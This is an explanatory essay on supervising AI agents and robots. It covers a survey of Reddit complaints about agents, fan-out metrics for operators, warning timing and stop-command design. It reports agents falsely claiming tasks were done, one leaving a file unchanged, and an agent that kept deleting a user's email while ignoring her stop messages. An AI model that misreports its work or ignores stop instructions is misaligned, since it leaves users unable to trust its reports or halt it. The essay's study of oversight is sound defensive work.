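An agent that misjudges its remaining time or tokens does less harm if somebody notices soon enough to step in. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied what people complain about after they hand work to a software agent. They collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, then used a language model to search them for reports of an agent handling a task in a way its user didn't expect. The model identified 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts.

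The most common complaint, at 15.4% of instances, was an agent that kept running without making progress. In another 9.1%, the agent used far more resources than the task seemed to need, and in 4.5% it stopped before finishing. The combined share of these three problems rose over the 18 months, while the share of failures to follow instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21%. One explanation the researchers offer is that agents have become better at following instructions, so people give them longer tasks, which leave more room for waste.

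These figures don't show how often agents fail, because people tend to post about unusual or infuriating experiences and nobody counted the tasks that went well. The researchers also excluded outages and slow responses, which they treated as platform faults rather than agent conduct, so the count omits some of the clearest shortages of connectivity and computing time. It also includes loops that no shortage caused.

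Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, nearly half of them software engineers, to learn how often users meet these failures. Only half the participants described a specific failure when asked to recall one. Each participant then read short scenarios and rated five of the 23 types of failure. Of the 17 people who rated running without progress, 11 had experienced it. With so few raters, the true share among similar users could be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. The types participants had met most often were not the ones that appeared most often on Reddit, which is a good reason not to treat the posts as a measure of prevalence.

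Participants also rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. They generally rated the more serious types as harder to notice (the rank correlation between severity and ease of noticing was −0.61). Falsely reporting work as done was among the severe, hard-to-notice failures, while stopping early seemed relatively mild. Part of this pattern may come from unfamiliarity, because people who had never encountered a failure rated it as more serious and harder to notice than people who had. But the pattern also fits the posts, in which one user found out only later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had updated them.

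### Telling one shortage from another

Someone who notices a problem still has to work out what ran short. The table lists six outward signs, with checks that don't rely on the machine's own explanation. The last column gives the basis for linking each sign to a shortage. "Inference" means the link follows from how the machines work, but nobody has measured it. The checks are mostly inference too.

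| Sign | Shortages that can cause it | What would tell them apart | Basis for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Empty battery, lost link, or full memory that keeps the computer restarting | The last battery reading, and whether a very short signal gets through | Spacecraft and drone investigations |
| Late response | Overloaded processor, slow network, or too few human helpers | The times at which the request arrived, work on it began and the answer left | Inference, except that Waymo's backlog shows the effect of too few helpers |
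| Repeated restarts | Full memory, failing power, or an urgent task that missed its deadline | Free memory, voltage and unfinished tasks just before each restart | Spirit, Lunar Trailblazer and Mars Pathfinder |
| Loop of the same actions | History lost in compaction, or a spending cap that the software mistakes for a temporary limit | Whether the loop began just after compaction, and the code in any error message | Inference (users report loops, but seldom know the cause) |
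| Premature claim of completion | Too few tokens or too little time left, or unfinished steps lost in compaction | The budget left at the time of the claim, and whether the summary still lists the missing steps | Inference |
| Forgotten instruction | Full context window, followed by truncation or compaction | Whether the instruction is still in the context | Experiments on compaction |

Most of these signs can also appear when no resource has run short. If the "forgotten" instruction is still in the context, the agent has broken a rule it could read, and a larger context window won't help. A loop may come from an ordinary bug or a malicious tool server.

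### Neglect time and fan-out

All of these checks take a person's time, and many operators look after several machines at once. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a way to estimate how many one person can handle. Neglect time is how long a machine can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working well again. The number of machines is the fan-out, which Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, write as

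fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a delivery robot can travel for 10 minutes between requests for help, and each request takes the operator 1 minute. While that robot travels, the operator can help ten others, so the fan-out is 10 ÷ 1 + 1 = 11. Then snow covers the kerbs, and every robot needs help after only 1 minute of travel. The fan-out falls to 1 ÷ 1 + 1 = 2. An operator who still has 11 robots needs 11 minutes to help each one once. In that time, each robot gets 1 minute of help, travels for 1 minute and waits for 9.

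Neglect time therefore depends on both the surroundings and the robot. Olsen and Goodrich compare it to communication delay, since in both cases the machine has to operate without human input for a while. Designs that help a robot work over a slow link, such as giving it a series of points to drive through, also let its operator look away for longer. Driving more slowly lengthens neglect time too, though the robot may get less done.

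The formula resembles the one for processor utilisation. Each robot in the example takes up 1/11 of the operator's time, so 11 robots take all of it. But *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. At that limit, the operator could look after seven robots before the snow and only one after it.

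For a mixed fleet, Crandall and colleagues require each machine's neglect time to be at least as long as the interaction times of all the others combined. Suppose three robots have neglect times of 10, 10 and 2 minutes, and interaction times of 1, 3 and 1 minutes. They fail the test because the third robot can manage alone for only 2 minutes, and the other two may need 4 minutes of help between them. The three robots would keep an operator busy only about two-thirds of the time, so a company that looked only at how busy its operators were would miss the problem.

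### Testing the predictions

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, gave each participant 18 simulated robots to search a maze and counted how many were moving at a time. When the robots could plan a route around nearby obstacles, an average of 5.1 were moving in a cluttered maze and 9.1 in a more open one. For robots that stopped at every obstacle, the averages were 1.5 and 1.8.

They also found that neglect time is hard to measure in advance. When they left a robot alone and timed how long it kept making progress, the result was much longer than the neglect times in actual use. Users stepped in early when they saw a dead end ahead, and gave shorter tasks to robots they didn't trust. These simulated robots never crashed, so people would probably trust real ones even less.

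Crandall and colleagues measured robots one at a time and used the results to predict how quickly teams would finish a task. The predictions were usually close, and they ranked the teams in nearly the right order. The predicted times were too long for simple robots in complicated surroundings, because the operators switched to stationing robots in different areas and ignoring each one until a target appeared nearby. The formula assumes that no robot can do another's job, but the operators could choose whichever robot was closest.

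*Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) reports a less favourable test. Twelve people used teams of two to eight simulated robots to fetch objects from a maze in eight minutes. They gained a point for each object and lost one for each robot still inside when time ran out. They did best with between four and six robots. With larger teams, they collected no more objects and left more robots behind.

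The table shows the average times in seconds for each robot and the resulting fan-out. In the last column, interaction time includes waiting time.

| Robots in team | Interaction | Neglect | Waiting | Share of time waiting | Predicted fan-out | Predicted, with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18 | 22 | 9 | 18% | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 17 | 37 | 27 | 33% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 16 | 45 | 45 | 43% | 3.8 | 1.7 |
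| 8 | 16 | 52 | 68 | 50% | 4.3 | 1.6 |

(The paper gives 2.45 for the two-robot prediction, but its published averages work out at 2.2.)

The simple formula came close to the number of robots one person could supervise only when the researchers measured teams that were already too big. With two robots, operators had time to return to each one before it needed them, which shortened the measured neglect time. Someone who ran a trial with two robots would have concluded that the limit was about two.

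Including the waiting time made the predictions steadier but much too low, probably in part because a robot that waits a third of the time can still add to the score. The best number of machines therefore depends on how much harm waiting does. Four to six was right for collecting objects, but it would be far too many if each robot stood in a traffic lane while it waited.

### Waiting, switching and false alarms

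A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell measured these delays separately. Twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones in two half-hour sessions, with the simulation running several times faster than real time. When two drones needed attention at once, the one in the queue waited 35 seconds on average, compared with 264 seconds for a drone whose problem went unnoticed while the operator was doing nothing else. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

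Adding all the waiting time to the formula reduced the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the software gave. For the delivery robots in good weather, one extra minute of waiting per request would reduce the fan-out from 11 to 6, since 10 ÷ (1 + 1) + 1 = 6. A company can shorten a queue by hiring more operators, as Waymo might have done before the San Francisco blackout. But more staff won't necessarily help if the operators on duty have time to spare and are looking at the wrong machine.

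Simultaneous requests are a further difficulty, because the formula applies only when an operator can take the machines in turn. If 11 delivery robots stop together, the last one waits 10 minutes, however long they would normally run unaided. In *Introducing ROADS* (2025), a study of remote control for automated vehicles at road works, vehicles waited least when operators had one request and longest when they had four. Waiting times also varied most between operators at four requests, so an average would understate how long some vehicles wait for a slower operator.

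One person can supervise several machines well when each request is short and waiting does no harm. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one person guided four robots at once as they handled objects in clutter. Each scene had a five-minute limit, so 20 scenes could take up to 100 minutes of the person's time if run one at a time, but at most 25 minutes if run four at a time. With four robots, planning took slightly longer and fewer attempts succeeded. In *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), a study of large swarms of simple robots, some tasks had no clear point at which adding robots stopped helping.

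Switching between machines also takes time. An operator has to remember what a machine was doing before deciding what it should do next, and Crandall and colleagues note that the machine's performance may keep falling in the meantime. The operator should therefore turn to the machine before its performance falls to the minimum acceptable level. In the maze experiment, choosing the next robot took only about 1.7 seconds, but a single map showed every robot's position, and a label beside each robot's button showed when it needed help.

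Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) object in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that fan-out also ignores false alarms. Suppose each delivery robot sends one false alarm for every real request, and the operator needs half a minute to dismiss it. Each robot then takes 1.5 minutes of attention for every 10 minutes of work, so fan-out falls from 11 to 10 ÷ 1.5 + 1, or about 7.7.

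### Keeping an operator's attention

With better automation, operators get fewer requests but also have less reason to watch. *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel and Pinciroli, 2019) describes an "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which people perform badly because they are not engaged in the task, don't know its current state, or don't trust the system or each other. Cummings and Mitchell point out that boredom, like overload, can reduce an operator's awareness.

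In the most automated version, the drones carried out some actions unless the operator vetoed them within 30 seconds. Operators still missed other problems, which accounted for the 36% fall in predicted fan-out. A veto period is useful only if somebody is watching. If a software agent gave a user 30 seconds to object before it deleted files, it would delete them even if the user was at lunch and never saw the warning.

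Another version of the software predicted busy periods, highlighted them on a timeline up to 15 minutes ahead and suggested how to avoid them. Operators fixated on the warnings, spent their free moments rearranging the schedule, lost track of the drones and ended up with long queues. Only three people used each version, so the comparison is weak evidence of the effect's size, but it does show that a correct warning can do harm by drawing attention away from something more urgent.

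There is less evidence on how well people take over after long inactivity. The maze sessions lasted 8 minutes and the drone sessions 30, and operators had regular work to do in both. Someone whose fleet has run without trouble for five hours may need much longer to understand a sudden problem. Cummings and Mitchell couldn't separate the time operators spent understanding the situation from the time they spent solving the problem. A company could measure this itself by staging a fault late in a quiet shift, and should use the result to decide how early its machines need to signal for help.

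### What to show, and when to warn

The most useful figure for an operator is probably the time left before somebody has to act. "Must turn back in 12 minutes" can be compared across a whole fleet, but "Battery 40%" means something different for a robot beside its depot than for one an hour away. For a software agent, the display could show the elapsed time, the time of the last real progress, and the tokens left after reserving enough for the final report. These figures should come from the software that runs the agent, not from the agent itself, because agents often underestimate the tokens they need and recognise failure late.

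Supervisors need more than a list of machines sorted by urgency. *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (2022) describes a display that put the four most imminent tasks at the top of a list. The list became inefficient as the number of robots grew, especially when the supervisor had to postpone tasks and do them out of order. A better display would also keep postponed tasks visible and show how long each machine can still wait.

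The layout of the display also affects how many robots one person can keep moving. When Olsen and Wood gave people a smaller display that forced them to scroll, the average number of planning robots in motion fell from 5.1 to 4.0, though the robots had not changed. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), on robots that explored tunnels and caves, reports that seemingly small additions to the display drastically reduced the supervisor's workload. The robots' developers had planned for very little human involvement. But at their first field event, the supervisor noticed that robots were sometimes reporting the wrong objects in the wrong places, so the developers added ways for a person to take control.

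For software agents, Mittal and colleagues recommend organising the display around the user's goals instead of listing every action in order. Before starting work, the agent could show how it has interpreted the task. Afterwards, the system could supply its own evidence, such as screenshots, so the user doesn't have to trust the agent's report. One participant in their survey now always checks the actual file changes before accepting them. For someone supervising 20 agents, software would have to do some of this checking, such as confirming that all 15 files have changed.

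A warning has to arrive early enough for someone to notice it, understand it and respond. The drone 3 km from home, for example, has to turn back when it has 26.7 Wh left. The operator may need four minutes to notice a warning and two more to decide. At 200 W, the drone will use 20 Wh in those six minutes, so it should give the warning at 46.7 Wh. If nobody has answered when the charge reaches 26.7 Wh, it should turn back by itself.

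A software agent uses no tokens while paused, so unless it faces a deadline, it can stop at a safe point and wait for an answer. Some of the shortages predicted by earlier warnings will never happen, and each warning takes up the operator's attention. It would be sensible to interrupt the operator only when there is something to decide, and to show everything else on the display without an alert.

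### Stopping an agent that doesn't cooperate

Noticing a problem in time helps little if the operator can't stop the machine. Summer Yue saw her agent deleting email, but she sent her stop messages to the same agent that was ignoring her instructions. Even an agent that tries to stop may fail. In one post that Mittal and colleagues paraphrase, an agent apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times.

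A stop command should therefore act on the ordinary software around the model. That software can block all further tool calls, end the agent's processes and cancel its access to accounts without relying on the model. The command also has to stop any other agents or scheduled jobs the agent has started. The user should be able to send it from a phone, which Yue could not do. The evidence for this design comes from incidents like hers, not from experiments comparing different stop commands.

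Physical machines need a command path that bypasses the main computer, such as the hardware that put the Spirit rover into crippled mode when its software was malfunctioning. They also need a rule for what to do when the link is lost and no command can reach them. The operator's system could send a renewal every minute, and the machine would enter its fallback state if it missed several in a row. For a machine in motion, "stop" should usually mean entering the fallback state, because a drone that cuts its motors will fall. For a software agent halfway through a database change, "stop" may mean restoring the saved copy.

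Finally, the operator has to confirm that the command worked, and the agent's reply is poor evidence that it did. Spirit's team knew the rover had shut down because two beeps they had asked for never came. Yue could have checked whether messages were still disappearing from her inbox.
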